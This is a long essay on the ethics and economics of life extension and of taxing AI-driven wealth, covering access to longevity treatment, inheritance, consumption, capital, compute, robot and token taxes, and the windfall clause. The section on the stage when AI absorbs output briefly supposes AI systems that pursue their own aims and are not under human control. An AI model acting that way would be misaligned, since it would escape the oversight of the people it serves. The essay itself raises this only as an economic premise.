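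Davis thinks justice requires society to subsidise access as far as it can afford. In a review of *New Methuselahs*, Nicholas Agar reports that Davis would give those who can pay immediate access and tax them a bit more to help the others. Agar doubts this would raise enough if the first treatments were very expensive. Suppose one person in 100 buys the treatment for 200,000 dollars and pays a 10 per cent surcharge. The surcharge raises 20,000 dollars, a tenth of the price of one treatment, to help the other 99. If the price later fell to 2,000 dollars, that money would treat ten of them. A surcharge on buyers could start a programme of wider access, but most of the money would have to come from a broader tax.

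Harris also mentions a large "immortality tax" on people who take the treatment, but he suggests it as a way to limit population growth. A tax high enough to put people off would make access more unequal, unless the state spent the revenue on treating people who couldn't pay.

### Whether people who die young should come first

Some bioethicists object to governments funding life-extension research in the first place. They argue that a fair society should first help those who have the least, and people who die young have had the least life. Money spent on making long lives longer can't also prevent early deaths. When bioethicists made this argument in the 2000s, life expectancy in several African countries was below 40, about half that of rich countries. MacLean (2024), in *Longevity*, sees no justification for countries such as the United States and Britain to spend health budgets on extending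 the normal lifespan.

Demographic research gives this objection some support. According to *Normalized lifespan inequality*, saving lives above the age that separates early deaths from late ones makes lengths of life more unequal across the population. A health service that wants to make lives both longer and more equal in length may therefore have to choose between these goals.

Davis replies that someone who controlled all of society's spending might well fund other needs first, but nobody has that control. An official or investor controls only a small part of the money and has to do some good in a partly unjust world. Agar answers that people can criticise how others spend money without controlling it themselves. Billionaires may spend their money on Porsches or longevity research, but they could do something morally better with it. Agar seems right, though his point justifies criticising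 billionaires but not stopping them. It applies more strongly to public budgets, which belong to everyone.

Another reply is that research on ageing may also prevent early deaths. Harris expects life extension to come as a side effect of treating heart disease, cancer and dementia, and he thinks it would be almost impossible to refuse people those treatments. Heart disease and cancer kill many people before 70 in rich and poor countries alike, though a drug that slowed ageing would do little for children with malaria.

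The objection also uses age to judge who has had less than a fair share. *Healthcare Priorities* describes the philosopher Christine Overall's reply that racism, sexism and disability discrimination have denied many older people the opportunities that a long life is supposed to bring. Harris makes a similar point about the "fair innings" view, which holds that people have had their fair share of life by about 70. By that measure, Nelson Mandela had already had his fair share when he left prison at 71.

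These replies show that age is an imperfect guide to who should get priority, but they barely weaken the case for putting the youngest first. A child who dies at five has missed nearly all of life, however much injustice other people have faced. The objection is therefore a good reason to put preventing early deaths first in a public budget, but not to exclude ageing from it.

### Whether justice requires giving it to everyone

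Masny goes further than Davis in *Healthspan extension, completeness of life and justice*, arguing that people are owed the treatment because justice requires everyone to have enough opportunity for a complete life, with satisfactory amounts of achievement, love, social contribution, recognition and pleasure. Many people, especially the poor, lack that opportunity, and 20 more healthy years would give them a better chance. Someone who now has to choose between having children and training for a career could do one after the other, and an injury that took years to heal would no longer end a cyclist's hopes.

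Masny says the conclusion follows from any plausible view of fair shares, whether it asks for equality, priority for the worst off or enough for everyone. The detailed argument uses only the modest assumption that having enough matters especially. The claim about the other views needs some qualification:

- Equality supports sharing the treatment once some people have it. Before then, not developing it would also keep people equal.
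- The priority view supports treating the poorest first, but if the price of one treatment could save several children's lives, it would favour saving the children.
- A view that asks for enough supports the treatment only if 20 years would bring people up to or nearer the required level.

Masny accepts that governments should compare life extension with other ways of improving people's opportunities, and that justice is not the only consideration. All three views count against letting price alone decide who gets the treatment, but it is less clear that any of them requires a government to develop the treatment.

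Masny responds to the possible objection that longer lives would only hide the real problem, poverty. Nobody is about to abolish poverty, Masny argues, and doctors don't withhold today's imperfect cancer treatments to speed up the search for a cure. But Masny's suggestion that longer lives would help poor people improve their position depends on everything else staying the same. A warehouse worker would have more time to save for university, but she would also compete for jobs with graduates who could work 20 years longer.

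Masny would offer the treatment to everyone, including the rich. Officials could limit it to people who had lacked opportunities only by investigating each applicant's life, and the stigma would discourage some of those who needed it most from applying. Supporters of universal basic income make the same argument against means tests.

### What is different about a gap in lifespan

People who can't afford life extension could also lose the respect of other citizens. Blake argues that democracy depends on people sometimes accepting less than they could get because they take other citizens' interests seriously. They are willing to do this partly because they see that other lives resemble their own. Rich and poor people both turn 30 and 50, choose careers and partners, and know roughly how much time they have left. If the rich expected to live twice as long, a 50th birthday would no longer mean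 the same thing to rich and poor people. Blake cites evidence that wealthy people already tend to blame poverty on defects in the poor, and he fears that a biological difference would make this worse.

The concern fits a tradition in which equality means that people treat one another as equals or have the same social status, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2002) distinguishes from everyone getting the same. It also escapes the levelling-down objection, because the excluded would benefit from a smaller gap through better treatment by their fellow citizens. But Blake doesn't consider the concern a decisive reason to condemn life extension.

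There is no direct evidence for Blake's prediction, since no society has had such a gap. Smaller gaps are common. In Germany, the difference in life expectancy between the highest and lowest income groups is almost nine years for men and over four for women, according to *Evidence-based policy-making*. But these are averages, and many poor people outlive many rich ones, so nobody can tell from a person's income when they will die. A treatment that reliably doubled lifespans would create a much more visible gap. The effect on democracy would probably also depend on how long the treatment stayed expensive. If most people got access within 15 years, rich and poor people of the same age could still expect similar lifespans.

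### How much a longer life adds to a fortune

A gap in lifespan could also widen the gap in wealth. In the interview with Utrecht University, Wareham says that in a much older society, the wealthy very old are likely to be dramatically richer than the young. If a fortune outgrows the economy by 3 per cent a year, its size relative to the economy increases about 2.4-fold in 30 years and about 84-fold in 150. An owner who began with 0.1 per cent of a country's wealth would have more than 8 per cent of it after 150 years. This growth could not continue indefinitely, because the fortune would equal the whole country's wealth after about 234 years.

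Heirs can also keep a fortune invested, so the table compares an owner who never dies with several families over 150 years. In each family, whoever owns the fortune dies every 30 years, the last time in year 150. All figures are relative to the size of the economy.

| What happens | Family's total | Each heir's part |
|---|---|---|
| The first owner never dies | 84 times the start | No heirs |
| One heir or a trust gets everything | 84 times | 84 times |
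| Two heirs share equally at each death | 84 times | 2.6 times |
| Heirs spend more, so the fortune's lead falls to 1% a year | 8 times | 8 times |
| One heir, 40% tax at each death | 6.6 times | 6.6 times |
| Two heirs, 40% tax at each death | 6.6 times | 0.2 times |

Dividing an estate among heirs leaves each of them much less rich than an owner who never died would be, but it doesn't change the family's total wealth. If each heir marries someone equally rich and has two children, division doesn't reduce individual fortunes either. Spending and taxes do reduce the family's total.

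Trusts can prevent much of the division and spending of fortunes. Trammell and Patel note that family trusts have become easier to set up, and expect them to become more common under full automation, because an heir who wasted a fortune could never earn it back by working. American charitable foundations must generally spend at least 5 per cent of their assets a year, but this requirement would hardly slow their growth if their capital earned many times that rate.

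An owner who lives for 150 more years could also lose the money to fraud, war or a bad investment. If the chance of losing everything this way were 1 per cent each year, only about 22 per cent of fortunes would last that long.

Longer lives may do more to prolong a founder's control than to preserve a founder's wealth. A trust can preserve the money after the founder dies, but heirs and trustees seldom have the founder's authority, and they may disagree. Some companies also tie control to particular people. Anthropic's founders, for example, keep their controlling vote only while enough of them stay. If they lived for centuries, their control could last that long too.

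### Inheritance taxes when people live longer

Trammell and Patel favour taxing large inheritances and subsidising small ones, perhaps starting with a payment to every baby. They reason that people generally care less about what they leave to their heirs than about what they will spend themselves. About half of what people leave is money they would have used if they had lived as long as they planned. A tax on inheritances should therefore discourage saving less than a tax on the capital or spending of the living. They don't argue that heirs have done nothing to deserve the money, since in a fully automated economy hardly anyone's income would depend on merit.

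Longer lives would postpone this tax. If an owner makes a fortune at 50 and dies at 85, it goes untaxed for 35 years and grows 2.8-fold relative to the economy at the rate used above. If the owner lives to 150, it goes untaxed for 100 years and grows 19-fold. The state eventually taxes a larger fortune, but until then the owner can use all of it to buy companies or influence politicians.

This delay might happen only once. If everyone lived to 150 but still had children at 30, each child would die about 30 years after the parent, so after the initial delay the tax would be collected as often as before. It would be collected less often if people also had children later, which Masny expects longer healthy lives to allow. A 40 per cent tax every 30 years reduces a fortune as much as an annual tax of about 1.7 per cent, while a 40 per cent tax every 50 years is equivalent to about 1 per cent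 a year.

If people stopped ageing, a tax on wealth at death would raise very little. Harris cites a calculation by the biologist Steven Austad that people who died at the same rate as today's 11-year-olds would live for 1,200 years on average. A 40 per cent tax at death would then collect only about 0.03 per cent of private wealth a year.

Governments could tax large fortunes on fixed dates instead. Some already do this with trusts, which have no death to trigger an inheritance tax. Every 21 years, Canada taxes many trusts on their gains as if they had sold their assets, while Britain charges many trusts up to 6 per cent of their value every ten years. Trammell and Patel also suggest a minimum rate of spending for individuals, like the one for foundations. Either rule would work however long the owner lived. But owners would expect to be alive when they had to pay and might save less, so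 either rule would lose much of the advantage that Trammell and Patel see in inheritance taxes.

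## Tax theory: taxing automated output, computing hardware and capital

Taxes on inheritances, wealth and AI may all lead owners to save and invest less. If they do, the state takes a larger share of a smaller economy, and people who own nothing may gain little. Economists worked out long ago which taxes discourage saving and investment the least. Much of the recent research on taxing AI applies those results to an economy in which machines do most of the work.

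### What firms buy and what investors earn

Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved in 1971 that, under certain conditions, a government should tax what people consume and not the things firms use to produce it. Economists call this production efficiency. Suppose a bakery can pack its bread with a robot that costs 100 dollars a week or with workers who cost 110. A 20 per cent tax on robots raises the robot's cost to 120, so the bakery hires the workers. The tax raises no revenue, and people who could have produced something worth 110 dollars elsewhere do a job that a robot could do for 100. If the state taxes bread instead, the bakery keeps the cheaper method and the state still raises revenue.

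The example assumes that the workers could find other work at the same pay. Much of the case for robot taxes comes from situations where they can't.

Another result is that the state should tax rent heavily and the normal return lightly or not at all. The earlier data centre cost 100 million dollars and needed to earn 8 million a year to justify the investment. It earned 20 million, so a plain 40 per cent tax on its income would still leave its owner 12 million. The same tax on a second data centre that earned only 8 million would leave its owner 4.8 million, which is too little to justify the investment.

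A cash-flow tax avoids this problem. The company deducts the full cost of the data centre from its taxable income in the year it builds it, but cannot deduct interest. At a rate of 40 per cent, the deduction saves 40 million dollars, so the company has 60 million of its own money at stake. If the data centre earns 8 million a year, the company keeps 4.8 million, which is still 8 per cent of 60 million, so it goes ahead with the project. If the data centre earns 20 million, the state collects 8 million, of which 3.2 million is a normal return on the 40 million it gave up at the start and 4.8 million is 40 per cent of the rent.

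Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, point out two difficulties: the state has to relieve losses as fully as it taxes gains, and what looks like rent may be a reward for risk. Suppose ten investors each put 10 million dollars into AI startups. Nine lose everything and the tenth gets back 110 million. Together they have made 10 per cent, but the winner appears to have earned an enormous rent. If the state taxed the winner's gain heavily without refunding part of the other nine's losses, people would have little reason to invest.

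Taxing the normal return penalises people for waiting to spend their money. At 5 per cent a year, savings grow 4.3-fold in 30 years. A 40 per cent tax on the return cuts the rate to 3 per cent and the growth to 2.4-fold. The tax reduces what the saver can spend by 44 per cent after 30 years and 68 per cent after 60, while someone who spent the money at once would have paid nothing. An owner who expected to live much longer would face a heavier penalty on long-term saving, even at the same tax rate.

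### While people are still the main consumers

Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages. In the first, AI takes over most work, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. The main tax base in rich countries, wages, then shrinks. If α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly the amount of work people do responds to their pay after tax, the most that a tax on wages can raise, as a share of output, is

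(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

If ε is 0.5, a tax on wages can raise at most about 52 per cent of output when capital receives 30 per cent of income, and under 10 per cent when it receives 90 per cent. American governments now collect about 25 per cent of output in taxes. By this formula, no tax on wages could raise that much once the capital share passed 71 per cent. Revenue from the tax might still grow in absolute terms, since 10 per cent of a vastly larger economy could exceed all of today's revenue, but it would be small relative to capital owners' income.

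Korinek and Lockwood would replace most of the lost revenue with taxes on consumption. A constant consumption tax takes the same share of everyone's purchasing power, wherever it came from. If the rate is 25 per cent, a woman with 100 dollars can buy goods worth 80 and pays 20 in tax. The effect on her is the same as if the state had taken 20 per cent of her wages and, on the day the tax began, 20 per cent of her savings. A rich owner can delay the tax by not spending, but the untaxed money keeps growing, and the state eventually collects its share of a larger sum.

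In the model, replacing a tax on the normal return with a higher consumption tax can leave everyone at least as well off as before. The proof relies on strong assumptions, including that everyone can borrow freely and that nobody's skills change over time. People who can't borrow would pay the higher prices without gaining much from the better return on savings.

A flat consumption tax can redistribute a great deal if the state pays out the revenue equally. Suppose one person owns all the capital, another owns nothing, and the economy provides consumer goods worth 100 dollars before tax. With a 100 per cent tax on consumption, the state collects 100 dollars and gives each person 50. The person without capital can then buy goods worth 25 dollars before tax, and the owner gets the other 75. At a rate of 900 per cent, the split is 45 to 55. The tax gives the owner no reason to save less, but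 only if the owner expects it to be just as high next year. Trammell and Patel warn that rich people may delay spending until taxes are low if the state can't commit to keeping them high.

Nobody expects a government to collect a 900 per cent consumption tax, because people would buy on the black market or do more for themselves. Korinek and Lockwood give the example of a tax that makes a dishwasher more expensive but leaves washing up by hand untaxed. The harm from such distortions grows roughly with the square of the tax rate, so doubling the rate roughly quadruples the harm. Governments could reduce it by taxing some goods more than others, for example those that people use together with something the state can't tax. If consumption taxes reached their practical limit, Korinek and Lockwood would add a modest tax on the normal return to capital. The first small tax on capital does little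 harm to saving but immediately moves money from people with a lot of capital to people with none.

The Harvard economist Matthew Weinzierl thinks this stage would require less upheaval than it seems to. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), he notes that most rich countries already tax consumption, and that American tax breaks for saving make the income tax work much like a consumption tax for most households. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a consumption tax replacing every other tax in the United States would need a rate of 37.5 per cent, which is high but conceivable.

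Weinzierl is more concerned about people who lose their jobs. He doubts that a large basic income would be enough for them, and would use some of the revenue to top up the pay of people doing meaningful but badly paid work. Korinek and Lockwood would rather let people choose whether to work. They accept subsidizing work only if the work benefits others, or if people underestimate how much they themselves benefit from it.

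A consumption tax also does very little to limit concentrated control. An owner who spends little and reinvests the rest of their income pays almost nothing, and may control more of the world's compute each year.

### Once AI systems absorb the output

In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, most output no longer goes to human consumption. AI systems might use it for their own aims. The same mathematics applies if a few human owners already consume all they want and reinvest nearly everything. Consumption taxes would then miss most of the economy, so the state would have to tax capital directly, including its normal return.

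Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree. The more people take this year, the less there will be to harvest later. Suppose capital K grows to GK in a year, after the AI has spent what it wants on its own aims. The state takes a share τ of this for people to consume, and the remaining (1 − τ)GK is next year's capital. If the benefit of consumption rises with its logarithm, and people count each year's benefit at β times that of the year before, the part of the total benefit that depends on the tax is

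ln(τ)/(1 − β) + β ln(1 − τ)/(1 − β)².

The first term is what people gain from taking a larger share each year, and the second is what they lose because capital grows more slowly. The total is greatest when τ = 1 − β. Economists often put β at about 0.96, which gives a tax of 4 per cent.

This is 4 per cent of the whole capital stock, including the year's growth, and so a much heavier tax than 4 per cent of income.

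The logarithm implies a particular willingness to let consumption vary from year to year, which economists measure with a number σ. In the benchmark σ is 1. Korinek and Lockwood consider values below 1 more realistic, meaning that people want their consumption to be more even over time. The best tax is then

τ = 1 − β^σ G^(σ − 1).

With σ at 0.5 and capital growing by 20 per cent a year before tax, this gives about 11 per cent. Since growth will make people richer later, they prefer to take more now. The table starts with 100 units of capital.

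| | Benchmark (σ = 1) | Variant (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on capital | 4% | 10.6% |
| Amount people consume in the first year | 4.8 | 12.7 |
| Capital left for the next year | 115.2 | 107.3 |
| Share of the year's growth that the tax takes | 24% | 63% |

People would receive more under the variant for about 14 years, and less after that. The variant also depends on how fast capital grows. If capital doubled every year, the formula would give a tax of 31 per cent.

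The benchmark also depends on β. A society that cared more about the distant future might use 0.99, which would lower the benchmark to 1 per cent. People alive at the start would then get very little, even though some of them might be destitute. The model can't account for this because it has a single representative human, and so no inequality between people.

Korinek and Lockwood suggest that a nonprofit running advanced AI for everyone's benefit should release its resources at the same rate. At 4 per cent, the OpenAI Foundation would spend about $6.7 billion a year, roughly 160 times what it gave away in 2025.

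Weinzierl is unsure what it would mean to tax AI systems that humans did not control, and asks why those systems would allow it. The model does not address this, because it assumes that the state can collect the tax and that the AI will spend the same fraction of its resources on its own aims whatever the tax rate.

Weinzierl thinks that, if humans were still in charge, taxing capital would be less radical than the theory implies. Most countries already tax dividends, interest, capital gains and company profits, although standard models advise against taxing the normal return. He suggests that they do so partly because citizens would otherwise see the economic system as illegitimate. Citizens would have much more reason to see it that way if AI had made a few owners extremely rich, and a very rich society could easily bear some lost investment.

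### Where robot, compute and token taxes fit

Several taxes that sound alike fall on different sides of the line between production and consumption.

| Tax | What the state taxes | Who hands over the money | What it discourages | When Korinek and Lockwood would mainly use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute tax | Chips and data centres, or the computing they do | Owner of the hardware | Building data centres and developing AI | Once AI absorbs output |
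| Robot tax | Robots that a firm owns or operates | The firm | Automation | Once AI absorbs output |
| Token tax | AI output that households buy | AI company | Household use of AI | While people are the main consumers |
| Robot services tax | Services such as robotic cleaning for households | Service provider | Buying the service instead of doing the work | While people are the main consumers |
| Rent tax | Income above the normal return | Owner of the asset | Very little, if the state measures rent correctly | Throughout |

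Whoever pays a tax can usually pass some of the cost on to others. A cloud company that pays a compute tax will charge AI developers more, and the developers will charge their own customers more. The tax could therefore make AI harder to afford for the people it was supposed to help, unless the state gave them the revenue.

The Reason Foundation, an American think tank that favours free markets, opposes compute taxes mainly because they would slow useful innovation. Its piece *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* divides supporters into those who want to slow the spread of AI, much as governments tax cigarettes to reduce smoking, and those who want revenue to replace wage taxes. It responds to the first group that AI also helps with medicine, translation and engineering, and to the second that nobody knows enough about the future economy to rewrite the tax code now. It also quotes Korinek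 and Lockwood's remark that taxing AI computing resources "would be like taxing steel during the industrial revolution".

This is a sound objection to a compute tax as a general source of revenue today, and Korinek and Lockwood largely agree with it. It is weaker against a tax meant to help particular workers through a transition. The article also predicts that governments will measure a compute tax in tokens, which blurs the difference between taxing a company's data centre and taxing a household's use of a chatbot. The think tank regards consumption taxes that include AI services as a more moderate option.

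### Robot taxes while people still work

Production efficiency requires a government that can tax each kind of worker at a different rate. It could then let firms automate freely and compensate the workers who lost out. Real governments see people's incomes but not what they would have earned without robots, so there may be a case for a robot tax.

*Should Robots be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2017) models an economy in which robots replace workers in routine jobs and make other workers more productive. The government wants to support routine workers, but it can only base support on low income, and a highly paid engineer could qualify by working a few hours a week. A tax on robots narrows the wage gap between the two groups. The engineer then has less reason to cut hours to collect the support, so the government can give routine workers more.

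When the model uses figures for the American economy, the best robot tax is 7 per cent in the first decade, 3 per cent in the second, 1 per cent in the third and zero afterwards. The tax helps older workers who chose routine jobs before automation and cannot retrain. Once they have retired, it would mainly encourage young people to choose jobs that robots were about to take. Future governments would still be tempted to keep the tax, so the plan works only if the first government can bind its successors.

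Bill Gates has proposed taxing robots for a different reason, to replace the taxes that workers stop paying when they lose their jobs. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, a robot tax isn't needed for this purpose because automation raises output and total tax revenue.

Thuemmel (2023), in *Optimal Taxation of Robots*, finds that a government should subsidise robots while they are expensive and tax them once they are cheap. But the government can get most of the benefit by adjusting the income tax, and treating robots differently from other equipment adds almost nothing.

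Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, derive a formula for the best tax on robots using only an estimate of how robots change wages at different income levels, without specifying which jobs robots do. An April 2022 draft put the tax at 3.78 to 6.42 per cent, while Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*, reports 1 to 3.7 per cent of a robot's value for the published version. Costinot and Werning also show that the best tax may fall as robots spread, even if inequality is rising, because each additional robot then has less effect on wages.

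The evidence behind these figures comes largely from industrial robots in the United States between 1990 and 2007. AI that does office work could affect wages quite differently. Growiec and colleagues cite a result that taxing AI instead of traditional capital may become the better policy if AI leaves office workers at a disadvantage to manual workers. But these arguments all concern changing relative wages, so they apply only while people still earn wages. Korinek and Lockwood note that steering technology towards helping workers becomes ineffective once labour has lost most of its value.

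### Whether token taxes would raise much

A token tax is probably the easiest of these taxes to imagine in practice, since AI companies already bill many customers by the token. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue for it largely on grounds of enforcement. They would add a percentage to the price of AI output at the point of sale, for example 10 cents on a dollar's worth of tokens. They would exempt business use, as Korinek and Lockwood recommend, and AI companies with revenue below a threshold.

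Collecting the tax where the customer is has an advantage, because an AI company can move its profits to a low-tax country, or run its models there, but can't so easily move its customers. If a student in Nairobi pays for a model that runs in Virginia, Kenya gets the tax. A tax on data centres would raise almost nothing for Kenya, which has hardly any of the world's chips.

To stop AI companies from under-reporting their sales, Irwin and colleagues would make the cloud companies that run the models check them, in up to three steps:

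1. The cloud company compares the AI company's token count with its own records, without looking inside the model.
2. If this fails, it charges a standard amount based on the average number of tokens for that type of model and language. Norway has used a similar method to tax companies that might misreport their profits.
3. If this also fails, the AI company has to let outside auditors see how the model generated its output.

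Irwin and colleagues say that researchers haven't yet solved the technical problems in the first two steps, so for now auditors would need the intrusive third step. The same text can break into tokens in several valid ways. Some models produce long hidden reasoning that an outsider can't count, and a company could secretly run a cheaper model than the one it reports.

Some cloud providers also have a conflict of interest. Google runs its own models, and Google and Amazon each own part of Anthropic, whose models they host. Irwin and colleagues would place the same duties on a company that is both cloud provider and AI developer, but that company would then be checking itself.

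Much of this auditing may be unnecessary. If the tax is a percentage of what a household pays, the authorities need only the amount on the bill, and they already check bills for other sales taxes. They would need to count tokens if the tax were a fixed sum per token, or if the state wanted to tax free chatbots that show advertisements.

Irwin and colleagues prefer a token tax to a tax on computing operations because a more efficient model might need half as many operations to write the same web page. A tax on operations would then raise half as much, while they say a token tax would raise the same amount as before. This is true if the tax is a fixed sum per token. If it is a percentage of the price, and the company passes on its savings by halving that price, the revenue would also halve. AI prices have been falling far faster than that.

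Irwin and colleagues regard companies that run open-weight models on their own hardware as a major gap, because no cloud company can check them. They suggest an international register of advanced chips. But business use would be exempt, so a firm that ran a model for its own work would owe nothing anyway. The gap would matter mostly for households with powerful computers and companies that sold consumer services without a cloud provider.

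Irwin and colleagues present token taxes as a kind of robot tax, meant to remove the tax advantage that firms get from replacing people with machines. A token tax that exempts firms leaves this advantage in place, so it would raise money from AI but do little to protect jobs.

They also expect political resistance, since the United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its companies' digital services and might do so again. They propose that a large group of countries, such as the European Union, act together. They would phase in the tax only after AI profits had become very large, which would reduce the harm to innovation but also delay the revenue.

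Growiec and colleagues doubt that revenue from a token tax would last. They find that the tax could reduce inequality more than a tax on capital in the short run, because fewer people own AI software. But they expect software to become abundant and income to move to the owners of the hardware it runs on. A 10 per cent tax on software income would raise 2 per cent of national income if software earned 20 per cent of that income, but only 0.1 per cent if software's share fell to 1 per cent. They judge the token tax the least effective of the policies they compare.

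The finding depends on what the state taxes. Growiec and colleagues treat a token tax as a tax on software owners' income, whereas Irwin and colleagues would tax the whole price. Suppose a household pays one dollar for an AI service, of which 90 cents covers the hardware and 10 cents goes to the software's owner. A 10 per cent tax would raise one cent if applied to the software income and 10 cents if applied to the price. A tax on consumers' bills therefore need not lose its base when income moves to hardware. Its base would still be narrow, because it would leave out all the AI businesses use and everything else households buy. A general consumption tax would cover both, since the price of bread includes the cost of the AI the bakery uses.

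To reach hardware owners' income directly, Growiec and colleagues favour taxes on capital, including compute and robots, or broad public ownership. They also discuss a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for governments to cap the total production of robots and compute, auction tradable permits to build them, and pay the revenue to citizens. This has much the same effect on income as a tax on hardware, but is harder to evade because companies must buy a permit before they build anything. A tax on electricity would also reach data centres, and the necessary meters already exist.

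### A global tax on capital

Trammell and Patel would go further and tax all capital in every country, with higher rates for larger fortunes. They consider such a tax nearly unavoidable if a society wants to limit inequality under full automation, because rising wages would no longer stop the wealth gap between the biggest savers and everyone else from widening.

They acknowledge that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally, would not discourage saving in such an economy. But it would let nearly all capital end up with a few owners. The case for a progressive capital tax therefore depends on wanting to spread wealth itself and the power that comes with it, and is weaker for someone who cares only about what people can consume.

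The tax would slow growth by more than a capital tax does now. Today, long-run growth in rich countries comes mostly from technology that makes workers more productive, so lower saving makes a country poorer but doesn't permanently reduce its growth rate. In a fully automated economy, machines build more machines, and growth depends directly on how much of the output the machines' owners reinvest. Suppose capital earns 20 per cent a year and the owners reinvest 60 per cent of their income, so the economy grows by 12 per cent. If the state takes a quarter of the income and the recipients spend all of it, growth falls to 9 per cent. After 50 years, the economy is about a quarter of the size it would have been without the tax.

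People without capital can still be much better off with the tax. In the example, the economy grows 74-fold with the tax and 289-fold without it, but without the tax they get none of the income. Less growth would be lost if they saved some of what they received, so Trammell and Patel suggest subsidising saving by the poor. They still expect redistribution to slow growth if rich people's wealth grows faster.

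A heavy capital tax is a worse bargain before full automation. Brian Albrecht objected that it would hurt workers during that period, because they earn more when they have more machines to work with. The earlier production formula supports him, since at an elasticity of 2 a tenfold increase in capital raised total wages by about 64 per cent. If a tax prevented this growth, workers would lose those gains, although they might get some of the money back in payments from the state. The best time for a heavy capital tax is therefore after wages have stopped mattering much, but by then the owners may be powerful enough to block it.

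Owners could also shift their capital abroad. Existing factories are hard to move, but their owners can build new ones in another country. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, who responds to a tax rise in one by putting all new investment into the other. Suppose the investor starts with $100 million in each. At a return of 5 per cent, the investor has $10 million to reinvest in the first year, which raises the total in the low-tax country to $110 million. It takes around a decade for that country to have twice as much of the capital as the other. At a return of 100 per cent, the investor has $200 million to reinvest, and the low-tax country has three times as much by the end of the first year.

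Capital that wears out quickly leaves a high-tax country even faster, because its owner can stop replacing it there. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30 per cent of their value a year. At that rate, chips worth 100 million dollars would be worth about 34 million after three years without replacement.

Automation would also let owners locate production in more places. Companies now have to build factories where they can find workers with the right skills. A factory without workers could operate in an empty desert, at sea or eventually in space, until natural resources ran short.

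Governments have sometimes overcome tax havens by acting firmly. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30 per cent tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its long tradition of bank secrecy. But Switzerland's economy was much smaller than America's. Trammell and Patel fear that under full automation, a haven that attracted most of the world's capital could soon outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it. They hope AI will help governments monitor one another and keep their promises, but call this hope tenuous.

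Land and other natural resources can't move, and taxing them doesn't reduce their supply. But the tax can't exceed what the resources earn, or nobody will want to own them. Natural resources earn about 5 per cent of world income, so even a tax that took all of it would raise, as a share of output, about a fifth of what American governments now collect. Urban land would add to this, but Trammell and Patel expect its value to depend less on being near other people once production no longer needs people.

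For now, AI hardware is less mobile than their argument suggests. One Taiwanese company makes almost every leading AI chip, and large data centres are hard to hide, take years to plan and need a grid connection. The countries that control chip production could tax the chips when they are sold, wherever the buyer planned to use them. Part of the tax might fall on Nvidia's rent, which Korinek and Lockwood say the state could tax with little harm to investment. The tax would become harder to collect as other countries learned to make comparable chips, and most of the revenue would go to a few rich countries unless they agreed to share it.

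## Contracts and pledges: the windfall clause and what AI companies have promised

In a windfall clause, an AI company promises to share enormous profits before it has a serious prospect of earning them. The contract needs only the company's signature, so no government has to pass a tax. The money can also go anywhere, whereas most tax revenue usually stays in the country that collects it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested this in *Superintelligence* (2014). A company would pay its shareholders as usual up to a very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, and share everything above it among all of humanity. Bostrom thought this would cost almost nothing to promise, because any one company was very unlikely to reach the ceiling. He offered it as one way to serve his "common good principle", that superintelligence should benefit everyone. The Future of Life Institute's interview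 *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* links the lawyer's later, more detailed version to the same principle.

### What a company would owe

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, measure a company's yearly profit before income tax as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A threshold in dollars would become easier to reach as the economy grew, and advanced AI might make it grow very fast. The rates work like income tax brackets, so each one applies only to the profit within its bracket. World output is now roughly 120 trillion dollars a year, which gives these amounts:

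| Profit as a share of world output | Profit today | Rate within the bracket | Total owed at the top of the bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion (0.9% of profit) |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% | $2.17 trillion (18% of profit) |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% | No upper limit |

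O'Keefe and colleagues call these rates illustrative. In their example, a company that earns 5 trillion dollars in 2060, when they expect world output to be 268 trillion, would owe 488 billion, or about 10 per cent of its profit. Bostrom's ceiling would take 4 trillion from the same company, but would leave it no reason to earn more than a trillion. Under the graduated rates, the company always keeps at least half of each extra dollar.

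In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues knew of only one company whose profits reached the second bracket, the oil producer Saudi Aramco. Apple had earned about 0.06 per cent of world output in 2018. Nvidia has since passed the first threshold. Its net profit was 65.3 billion dollars in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Four such quarters would bring in 261 billion dollars, or about 0.22 per cent of world output. Nvidia has not signed a windfall clause. If it had, it would owe nothing on the first 120 billion dollars and 1 per cent of the remaining 141 billion, or about 1.4 billion dollars.

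Net profit is calculated after tax, so using it slightly understates what Nvidia would owe under the clause. Nvidia's operating profit, closer to the measure O'Keefe and colleagues use, was 77.5 billion dollars for the quarter, according to Ifeng's *First Results Since Jensen Huang's Resignation* (2026). If it earned that much every quarter, it would owe about 1.9 billion dollars a year. Whether calculated from net or operating profit, the sum is well under 1 per cent of that profit and less than 25 cents for each person on Earth. Nvidia's net profit would have to more than quadruple before the 20 per cent rate applied to any of it.

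The 1 per cent rate is deliberately close to what a typical large American company already gives to charity, because O'Keefe and colleagues want companies to get used to paying while little is at stake. Small payments would also make it harder for a company to argue later that it never meant to be bound by the contract.

A larger weakness is that the schedule applies to each company separately. If a single company earned 5 per cent of today's world output, or 6 trillion dollars, it would owe about 971 billion. If five companies earned 1 per cent each, they would earn the same total but owe only 54 billion between them. A few rivals sharing the AI market would therefore owe very little under the clause, even if the same few investors owned all of them.

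### Who would get the money

O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three possible recipients:

- A fund run by experts in fields such as public health and economics would pay for whichever projects did the most for human welfare.
- A trust would have every living person as an equal beneficiary and could pay out cash.
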